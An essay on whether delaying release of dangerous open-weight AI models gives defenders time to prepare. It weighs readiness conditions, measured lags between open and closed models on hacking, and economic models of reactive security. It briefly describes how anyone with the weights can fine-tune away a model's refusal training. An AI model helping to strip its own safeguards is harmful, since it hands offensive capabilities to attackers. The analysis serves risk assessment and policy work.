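# The objection that defences improve only after dangerous capabilities circulate

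## The objection and the release decisions it concerns

Some people want AI developers to withhold their most dangerous models, such as those that can break into computer systems or help someone make a pathogen, until society's defences are ready. They hope that defenders will use the delay to prepare. A common objection is that software companies, hospitals and governments begin serious work on a defence only once attackers have the capability, because until then they feel no need to pay for it, have no attacks to study and don't know quite what to defend against. If so, a delay would postpone the defence as well as the attack, and society would be as exposed at the end of it as at the beginning.

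### Open weights

An AI model's weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The largest published models have more than two trillion of them. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider this an overstatement, since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. But the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model.

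Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimated that they trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by only four to seven months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the institute's tests from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

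Nobody can take a published model back. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts, repair faults or shut the service down, but it can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but can never undo a release. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and other work in which the attacker got the safety-trained model to write the examples itself. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one competent team can strip the safeguards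 and publish the result for everyone else.

The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to do much about misuse, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses. Its example is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI published in August 2025. In OpenAI's tests before publication, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI concluded in its report that publishing the model could add new capabilities of this kind.

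A capability circulates once attackers in general can use it, which publication alone does not quite ensure. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to a few partners. Soon afterwards, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guessed that an open model of that size would need around a hundred processors, at some $10,000 a day. Smaller and rented models cost far less. Commey reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that a long attack on a practice network costs $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices, against about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models. Hardware is therefore a real barrier for an attacker who wants to run the largest model on private machines,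 but probably a minor one for an attacker willing to use a smaller or rented model.

### Readiness conditions

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights at once and never publishing them. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A readiness condition goes further than a staged schedule because the developer publishes the weights only once stated defences are in place outside the company.

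Sam Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay from the time of Meta's LLaMA-2, sets out an early, clear plan of this sort. Marks, an AI safety researcher, bases it on how cryptographers handle flaws. Someone who finds a weakness in a widely used scheme tells the affected parties, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, an old function for checking that data hasn't been altered, it allowed 90 days.

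Marks applies the same order of events to a company that wants to publish a model. Evaluators first try to elicit the model's most harmful capabilities, using fine-tuning, extra software and help from the best closed systems. They report any serious new harms it makes possible to the government, a monitor or the parties at risk. The developer then works with those who can address these harms until their systems can withstand everyone having the model. If the model can write expert scam e-mails aimed at thousands of individuals, somebody must first make a very reliable detector freely available. If it can guide a layperson to a new pathogen, the firms that sell synthetic DNA without checking orders must start checking or close. Once a certifying body, which Marks does not specify, confirms that the work is done, the developer may publish. Marks thinks LLaMA-2 would probably have been approved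 without any such work, since it enabled no significant new harm. A model with a catastrophic ability that nobody can defend against would never be published.

Marks departs from the cryptographers by not allowing the developer to set a deadline. If the remedy takes ten years, the developer must delay release for ten years. This removes the pressure that a publication date puts on a slow vendor, and Marks admits that the other parties "could drag their feet forever". He suggests that governments fine them. One commenter under the essay expected that, by default, the hardening and certification would not happen. Another feared that after four years the biological defences would still be missing and people would push for publication anyway. Marks himself only about half endorsed the plan, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could find all the harms in advance.

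The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, sets a softer condition. They weigh the exposure a release creates against societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. Exposure depends on what the model can do after modification, who might misuse it, and where people will run it. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience, so the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for a better-prepared one. Open weights also add to resilience, because defenders can adapt them to local needs. For Tse and colleagues, whether a release lowers net risk depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers, and they do not assume either outcome in advance.

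### The argument in steps

The objection applies to Marks's strict rule and to the graded one alike. Written out, it runs:

1. Before attacks begin, the people who would have to build or buy defences lack the incentive to do so.
2. They lack the data that they would need to make the defences work.
3. They lack a concrete threat to design against.
4. Withholding a capability therefore delays defence as much as it delays offence.
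5. Waiting therefore never satisfies a readiness condition.

Defenders can lack an incentive, data or a concrete threat without lacking the other two, so evidence for one of these premises does little to support the others. For example, a bank may be eager to pay for protection but not know what to buy, and a water company may know exactly which of its machines are vulnerable but have no budget to protect them until something breaks.

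The objection depends mostly on step 4, which is a claim about quantity. Suppose a defence takes $D$ months of work at the pace defenders manage once attackers have the capability. Let $P$ be the preparation period, the time between a capability becoming known and its circulation, which the AI policy specialist Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. If defenders work during that period at a fraction $r$ of their later pace, they will have done the equivalent of $rP$ months' work at the later pace when circulation begins. The exposure window, during which attackers have the capability and the defence is unfinished, then lasts $D - rP$ months, or zero if defenders have already finished.

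On the strong form of the objection, there is no defence before circulation, so $r = 0$. The window lasts $D$ months however long the developer holds back, and steps 4 and 5 both follow. On the weak form, defence is much slower before circulation, so $r$ is small. To use invented figures, if a defence needs twelve months of work at the pace defenders reach after circulation, and they work at a quarter of that pace beforehand, a six-month delay shortens the exposure window from twelve months to ten and a half. Only a delay of four years would close it. On the weak form, step 4 is false as it stands, since in this example each month of withholding delays the finished defence by three quarters of a month. Step 5 weakens from "never" to "not in the time anyone is likely to get". A single defence finished before attackers had the capability would refute the strong form as a universal claim. Nobody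 can settle the weak form without measuring how fast defenders work.

Marks's plan also differs from waiting because it has the developer get the defences built, which changes the incentives. A company that wants to publish then has a reason to pay for other people's protection, and a government can order it. The argument succeeds against this plan only if the developer and the government lack the incentive too, or if their money and orders would achieve little without data and a concrete threat.

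People easily confuse this objection with the claim that withholding fails because somebody else will publish a comparable model anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That claim concerns $P$, the length of the preparation period, not $r$. If every developer agreed to hold back, Uren's complaint would no longer apply, but the strong form of the objection still would, because it holds that even a perfect embargo would produce no defences. Uren recommends that governments tighten security across public and private systems to prepare for a time when everyone has a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer. This advice is sensible only if defenders can do much of the work before then.

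### Who holds which part

The technology companies that campaign for open weights argue that defenders need access to capable models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Microsoft, Meta and others, concedes that a developer loses control of published weights but says that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". NVIDIA, the chip maker, added in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own machines lose the ability to respond just when speed matters most. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, likewise warned in August 2026 that premature regulation could keep the best models from the people securing software.

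They could cite a recent case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models. The company's investigators first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own hardware. Commey notes that the episode does not show that publishing more model weights would have prevented the break-in.

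A developer can fix a lack of access by giving a model to chosen defenders and withholding it from attackers, but a hospital that lacks an incentive to act will leave the model unused. Commey models the access problem formally. Well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for the withheld model after a random time, at average rates $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$. Withholding gives these attackers more discounted time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$. With Commey's illustrative values, attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so withholding would delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey insists that this does not make publication the better choice. Publication also equips opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and access protects nobody until a defender has put a defence into operation.

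Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on open weights, states the incentive premise most plainly. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he writes that the public hates to prepare for threats and loves to react to them afterwards. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for dangers where it would be too late to learn from the first incident, and let the first serious misuse of open models prompt the public to react. He does not adopt step 4. If closed models are aligned, he expects their lead of about six months over open ones to help people get warning of, and prepare for, AI systems that turn on them.

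Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants wide access to closed models and bolder publication of American weights, but he contradicts the incentive premise. He argues that defenders are already losing and so have "strong motivation to adopt AI quickly". His case for publication is instead that diffusion cannot be stopped and that running the West's computers on models under Chinese control is dangerous. He has a point about cybersecurity, where attacks are so constant that hardly any defender is still waiting for the first one. But the weaknesses he most wants repaired, such as exposed administrator pages, missing second login checks and outdated software, are old and well known. They have survived years of attacks, which suggests that motivation alone does not get them fixed. His observation also has little bearing on engineered pathogens, because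 most of those who would need to defend themselves have never seen an attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also reject the strong form of the objection. They think restriction gains at most a few months, and they want governments to spend on resilience now, through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids. They accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time. They argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can act alone to restrict a company.

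Aspen Digital, the technology policy arm of the Aspen Institute, found a different bottleneck in the summer of 2026. Volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they had too few people to fix them. They had the data and a concrete threat. Attacks might bring them money for more staff, but finding flaws faster would only add to the backlog of repairs.

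Lambert comes closest to the objection on the data premise. He argues that open models close to the dangerous level make the danger easier to assess, and that the world should not depend on one private company's judgement of its infrastructure. This is a case for learning from weaker models, and it is related to the inoculation argument that early exposure builds lasting defences. AI Futures Notes makes a similar case about public access in general, arguing that delay probably reduces near-term misuse but may leave society less prepared for a later jump in capability.

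Marks has an answer to the point about a concrete threat. If evaluators show that a particular model can carry out a particular attack, defenders can design against that attack while the weights are still private. The strength of this answer depends on the evaluators, and Marks saw two reasons for doubt. Users vastly outnumber evaluators, and tools that appear after publication can make a harmless model dangerous.

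The case for letting defence follow attack is weakest in biology. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open weights and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. He doubts that broad access favours defenders, and worries that a capable model could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while the defence would take several years at best. If he is right, $D$ is so large that even a slow start is worth having, and the full exposure window could be catastrophic. Alexander hopes that small, clumsy attacks will come first and provoke a response. But he acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the point where AI doubles its deadliness and the point where AI multiplies it a thousandfold.

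## When delay helps defenders and when it only postpones the damage

A little arithmetic is enough to test step 4 of the objection, the claim that withholding delays defence as much as offence. The exposure window is $D - rP$ months, the full-pace work a defence needs less what defenders get done during the preparation period. It helps to split that period into two dates: $K$, when the capability becomes known, and $R$, when it circulates. With $e$ in place of $r$, to avoid confusion with $R$, the window is

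$$W = \max(0,\; D - e(R - K)).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the defence needs 18 months of work at full pace and that attackers get the capability six months after it becomes known.

| Pace before circulation ($e$) | Exposure window | Delay to the finished defence per extra month of withholding | Withholding needed to close the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 1 month | no amount is enough |
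| 0.25 | 16.5 months | 0.75 months | 72 months |
| 1 | 12 months | none | 18 months |

The third column follows from the date when defenders finish, which is $R + W = K + D + (1 - e)(R - K)$ while the window is open. Each extra month of withholding delays that date by $1 - e$ months, so withholding delays defence exactly as much as offence only when $e = 0$. At $e = 1$, the defence is ready 18 months after the capability becomes known, whatever the developer does with the weights. The pace could even exceed 1 if defenders had a strong model to themselves and no break-ins to deal with, and then defenders would finish sooner if the delay were longer.

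Even at $e = 0$, a delay has some value because the same 18 months of exposure begin half a year later, and people are free of the attacks until then. Routine changes made for other reasons may also help in the meantime, as when a hospital replaces a worn-out machine. But everyone goes without the model's benefits for those six months, and the postponed attacks may do more damage if more of life depends on computers by then. Postponement alone is a weak reason to withhold a useful model for long, though it is a better reason if the harm is a pandemic.

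The formula treats a defence as worthless until it is complete, which is often too pessimistic. If protection instead grows in proportion to the work done, each month of the window can be weighted by the share of work remaining. Total exposure is then $W^2/2D$, which is 9 months at $e = 0$, about 7.6 at $e = 0.25$ and 4 at $e = 1$. A six-month delay at quarter pace removes 16% of the exposure by this measure, compared with 8% under the simple formula. The weighted version fits repairs to separate machines fairly well, since each repaired machine is safer whatever happens to the others. The simple formula fits a single network, because an intruder needs only one way in.

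### Toner's adaptation buffer

The best-known case for using the preparation period is Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, that society is not set up to stop them reliably, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects their conclusion that only a strict and lasting restriction on access can manage the risk.

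Toner's reason is that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a fixed capability out of circulation, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. She estimates that the shift from needing a world-class cluster to needing a high-end gaming chip often takes only a couple of years. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a shorter estimate from August 2025, that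 models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

Restriction thus becomes more invasive and less effective with time, and it can only delay the spread of a capability. The delay is a useful buffer because defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner describes two ways to lengthen it. Limited restrictions, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private, move the date $R$ in the formula later, and better forecasting moves the date $K$ earlier. For example, companies run trials to measure how much their models help people trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

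Moving $K$ earlier is attractive because nobody loses access to a model. But a forecast adds useful time only if people act on it, and a hospital board may well do less about a predicted capability than about a demonstrated one. An earlier $K$ may therefore come with a lower $e$.

Toner's suggestions for using the delay include training the people who operate infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and planning for recovery after a major cyberattack. For biology, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She describes these suggestions as a non-expert's sketch. Several of them need no AI and no detailed knowledge of the coming attack, so a government could start on them early.

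The argument about costs establishes that $R$ will arrive but gives no information about $e$. If defenders don't use the buffer, the objection applies to Toner's plan as much as to Marks's. Toner knows that the work is not automatic, and asks for several ambitious, large-scale projects carried out urgently. She also accepts that the plan might fail. AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or overhauling the security of infrastructure may prove extremely difficult, which would make $D$ very large. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

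*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same distinction more systematically. Capability-modifying interventions, such as withholding, change which AI systems exist and who can use them. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm that follows. It can make harmful use harder (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Against AI-written phishing e-mails, a company could hide its staff's contact details, train staff to spot the messages, and plant false documents among the real ones in case a thief gets in. Remedies matter here because they reduce the harm done in each month of the window, even though they don't shorten the window. A hospital with backup power is still exposed to an attack on the grid, but suffers less from it.

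Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They recommend staged release because it gives people more time to do this. In one of their examples, the cycle started early, when two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. This puts $e$ above zero in one case, though a defence still has to be installed after it is funded. In their other example, by contrast, society took decades to act on the harms of smoking after they were widely understood.

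### How far open models trail on hacking

For cyberattacks, the lag between closed and open models gives a rough measure of $R - K$. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested each model on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

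The institute also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One test, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released slightly less than seven months earlier. The lag therefore ranges from four to seven months, compared with six to ten in 2025.

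AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence, because it rests on fewer tests and because a stalled run may reflect poor planning as easily as poor hacking. The simulated networks also contain no defenders. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, so the suite measures the skills that matter most in a serious attack less well. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

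Two other groups got similar results. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to the British institute, found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models on Epoch's own index of cyber benchmarks. It found that the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This does not show that the gap widened after July, since the tests and the models were different.

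The measured lag also depends on how it is counted, as Raschka (2026) shows in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using a general index of ability. When the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The figure on the day of release corresponds to $R - K$. By either count, the general lag looks shorter than the cyber lag. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months on average between January and May 2026.

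None of these lags is exactly the preparation period. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer willing to warn people could set $K$ before its own release date. Attackers may also need time after an open release to get the model running and remove its safeguards.

With $D = 18$, a lag of four to seven months leaves a window of 14 to 11 months if defenders work at full pace from the start, and 17 to about 16 months if they work at quarter pace. Since 2025 the lag has fallen by two or three months, which shortens the time to prepare by the same amount. Defenders at full pace lose two or three months of finished work as a result, while those at quarter pace lose less than one. If defenders do very little beforehand, the shrinking lag that worries AISI hardly matters to them, and raising $e$, the pace of that early work, would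 help far more than holding models back a little longer.

### Forecasts of the window

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, several people forecast when open models would catch up with it. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said defenders had about six months before open models matched the leading ones at finding bugs. In Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects other companies to have similar systems within a few months and Chinese open models to follow a year to a year and a half later. Amodei's estimate in May was six to twelve months.

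Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave a talk on 24 June 2026. His slides, *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (Clinton, 2026), include a plan for "the next 7-10 months". Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade-press report of the talk, explains the figure as the company's estimate of how far open models trail in advanced cyber capability. In the meantime, Clinton wants organisations to design their systems on the assumption that intruders will get in, use AI to detect and respond to them, and repair known flaws faster.

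Clinton also forecast in the talk's abstract that the danger would pass in two to five years, when every software company would check its code with a Mythos-class model before shipping it and new software would stop containing security bugs. If open models catch up in seven to ten months, the two forecasts together imply an exposure window of between 14 months and nearly four and a half years. Even 14 months is a long time, and these forecasts come from someone who expects defenders to win eventually.

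The window is probably longer for many organisations. Clinton's endpoint concerns new software, and according to one of the slides, critical infrastructure and operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery, will take longer. The forecast also calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the kind of model that this future requires. And it assumes that nobody steals the weights. Clinton writes that if they leak, the defenders' advantage "inverts overnight".

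### Who moves the dates

No single developer chooses $R$ in the formula, because a capability circulates when the first comparable model gets out, whoever publishes or leaks it. A company that withholds a closed model gains at most the time until an open model catches up, and one that withholds the best open model gains at most the time until the next open one. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even at $e = 1$, that delay shortens the window by only two weeks.

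A larger group of developers could delay circulation for longer. Raschka finds that the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one in general ability. If every Chinese developer held back and the Americans did not, circulation would be delayed by roughly three months. A delay of a year or more would require nearly every developer to agree to hold back, including those now far enough behind to benefit from breaking the agreement.

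$D$ also tends to grow during the delay. Toner frames the problem around a single capability, for which $D$ is fixed by definition, but a developer that withholds one model for a year will usually have a stronger one by the end of it. Attackers may then receive the old and new capabilities together. If each month of waiting adds $g$ months of defensive work, the work outstanding at release is $D + (g - e)(R - K)$, and waiting reduces it only if $e$ is greater than $g$. This is part of the reason some people want weaker models published first.

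Unfixed flaws seem to be piling up. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, Amodei said in May that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws that the company was keeping secret because only a small fraction had been fixed. A published fix can also leave users worse off than no fix until it reaches them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

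Some defences take a long time to build, however early the work starts. If the defence against engineered viruses that Amodei had in mind in Anthropic's July statement takes three years, six months of full-pace work before the capability circulates still leaves two and a half years without the defence.

The biggest simplification is using the same $e$ and $D$ for everybody. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that models like Mythos work best on software resembling what they were trained on, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. It considers it sensible to give the largest vendors early access so they can repair this software first. The same model helps less with industrial control systems, medical device software and regional banks' systems. Hendrycks, quoted in CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, adds that power plants and water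 systems often go years without updates, because new software may not work with the old equipment and one failure can set off others.

Suppose a browser maker needs three months of full-pace work to fix its defences, and a water company needs three years. During a six-month delay in release, the browser maker works at four-fifths of full pace and finishes before the delay ends. The water company works at a tenth of full pace, so the delay shortens its period of exposure only from 36 months to a little over 35. An average of the two would describe neither, and attackers who can no longer exploit the browser can turn to the water company.

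## Why organisations wait for attacks before paying for defence

The managers of a water company that does so little in advance may be careless, but careful managers could make the same choice. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which an organisation saves money by leaving a weakness open until somebody attacks it. These models are the theoretical support for the demand-pull account, which holds that people produce defences when someone feels a need for them and pays, not merely because the defences are technically possible.

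If the account is right, it explains why $e$, the pace of work before circulation, would be low. It supports the strong form of the objection only if defenders do nothing in advance, rather than too little.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) tried to explain why companies underinvest in security even when threats are known and defences exist. The usual explanation is that other people bear much of the cost of a breach. Their model, the iterated weakest link, leaves this out and shows that uncertainty alone can cause underinvestment.

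A defender owns something valuable, and an attacker can reach it by $n$ routes. One defence closes each route. The defender knows the price of every defence, since firewalls and monitoring software come with a bill, but can only estimate what each route would cost the attacker. The true costs scatter around these estimates, and $\sigma$ measures how widely. When $\sigma$ is large, a route that looked expensive may turn out to be the cheapest way in. The game runs in rounds:

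1. The defender decides which defences to buy, if any.
2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, finds the cheapest route that is still open.
3. If an attack by that route would pay, the attacker carries it out and the defender takes a loss. If not, nothing happens.
4. After an attack, the defender knows one route that needed closing, and can close it in the next round.

In the published example, the defender owns an asset worth $1 million and loses $25,000 in each successful attack. There are 25 routes of attack. The defender expects the cheapest to cost an attacker $15,000 and each further one $1,000 more. If there is no uncertainty and the attacker gains what the defender loses, only the eleven routes that cost $25,000 or less could be worth using, so the defender closes those eleven and is never attacked. Böhme and Moore then raise the uncertainty and compare a defender who can buy defences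 only once with one who can buy again in every round.

| Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Single chance: defences bought | Single chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with only one chance to buy defences responds to slight uncertainty by buying one extra. Under heavy uncertainty, the same defender gives up, because any affordable set of defences would probably miss the route an attacker would use. A defender who can buy again later starts with fewer defences as uncertainty grows and adds more where attacks show they are needed. At $\sigma = 1$, this raises the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4% to 6.1%, but it also raises the return on security spending from 31.2%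 to 52.8%, because the defender buys fewer defences that nobody would have tested.

British banks had a similar experience when they replaced card signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as they had expected, but thieves began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and fraud rose sharply in purchases where the seller never sees the card. The banks had not foreseen how fast this would happen. Once thieves had exposed these weaknesses, many banks paid for devices that check a customer's PIN for online payments and issued them to customers.

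The last two columns of the table fit the weak form of the objection well. But even at the highest uncertainty, the defender buys three defences before the first attack, so the model doesn't support the claim that nobody prepares. It also suggests that developers have an option besides publishing or withholding. If trustworthy tests of a developer's new model reduced defenders' uncertainty from 8 to 1, they would buy nine defences at the start instead of three, without being paid or ordered to.

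However, the model fits the preparation period imperfectly because its attacker is active from the first round. During the preparation period, an open route causes the defender no losses, so a company that can install a defence overnight can sensibly wait until just before the weights are released. A company that needs 18 months has a reason to start now, provided it believes the forecast and expects to bear the losses itself. One of Böhme and Moore's results is relevant to slow, expensive defences. When a defence requires a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender buys more protection in advance, because buying it piecemeal later is less attractive.

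### A defender who only reacts

Another model supports the objection better, because its defender does nothing in advance and still ends up well protected. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) represents an organisation's computers as points joined by links. An attacker moves along the links, for example from a public web server to the customer database behind it, and collects a reward at each point reached. The defender spreads a fixed budget $B$ over the links. Money spent on a link makes it more expensive for the attacker to use, but never blocks it completely.

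In each round the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which links the attacker used. The defender knows nothing about links that nobody has attacked, so the first attack meets no defence. After every attack, the defender gives a larger share of the budget to links on the attacker's path, with a bigger increase for those that are easy to defend, and a smaller share to the other links. Older attacks still count, so the defender does not spend the whole budget on the latest one. Barth and colleagues think that responding only to the latest attack would probably fail.

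They compare this defender with a planner who knows every link and reward from the beginning and chooses the best possible division of the budget, but has to stick to it. Over $T$ attacks on a system with $|E|$ links, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against the planner by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log |E|}{2T}} + \frac{B\left(\log |E| + \overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T},$$

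where $w$ measures how hard a link is to defend and $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w$ over all links. Both terms shrink towards zero as the attacks continue. For a system with 100 links and $w = 1$ throughout, the limit is about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. After a single attack it is seven times the budget, which is no reassurance at all.

The reactive defender can even do better than a planner who has misjudged what attackers want. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten equally accessible targets, and only one is worth anything. A planner who doesn't know which target is valuable has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker earns ten times what it would against a planner who knew. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable from the attacks. Barth and colleagues give the example of a software company that finds five equally serious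 flaws in its product. A planner would work equally hard on all five, while a reactive company could put more effort into the one that criminals are using.

Barth and colleagues' result applies when no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender notices attacks, for example with intrusion detection software.

Card fraud meets all of these requirements fairly well. A bank suffers many small thefts, can afford them, sees them on customers' statements and can reassign staff from one kind of fraud to another. An engineered pandemic fails the first condition, because the guarantee concerns an average over many attacks and does not help the people killed in the first. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that after a catastrophic attack there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. The second condition also fails,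 since a government cannot switch from stockpiling masks to making vaccines in a week. And if Amodei is right that the defence would take several years, even a government that survives the first attack and learns everything from it will be unprotected for that long.

Between these two cases, the answer depends on whose survival is considered. A hospital chain can survive several attacks that shut down its computers, so it meets the first condition as a business, but some of its patients may die as a result.

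For attacks that the defender can recover from, the advantage of reacting may also be fairly small. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) modelled attacks that come in bursts, with each attack making another more likely for a while. They assumed about 60 attacks a year on one organisation and an average loss of $10,000 per breach. They compared the best policy that adjusts spending after each attack with the best constant rate of spending, which starts before any attack and never changes in response to one. The adjustable policy produced 15% more net benefit for an organisation that started with little security and 2.6% more for one that started with a lot. An organisation that knows roughly how many attacks to expect therefore loses only a little by keeping a steady security budget instead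 of waiting to see what happens.

### Waiting to see, and who pays for it

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that a company may do well to wait before buying security. They treated the purchase as an option, in the financial sense. A company can rarely recover money spent on a defence, but it can still spend the money it holds back on defending against whichever attack turns out to matter. It should therefore buy early only if the losses it expects to avoid are worth more than keeping that choice open.

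In an example with invented figures, a company expects two attacks, a year apart, along the same route, which could be any one of four. A defence costs $40,000 per route, and each attack costs the company $50,000. If it buys all four defences now, it spends $160,000. If it waits for the first attack and then buys the one defence it needs, the total cost is $90,000. Buying only some of the four costs an amount between these two on average, so the company should wait. It should buy all four in advance only if an attack would cost it more than $120,000. If someone could tell it the route beforehand, it would spend $40,000 and suffer no attack.

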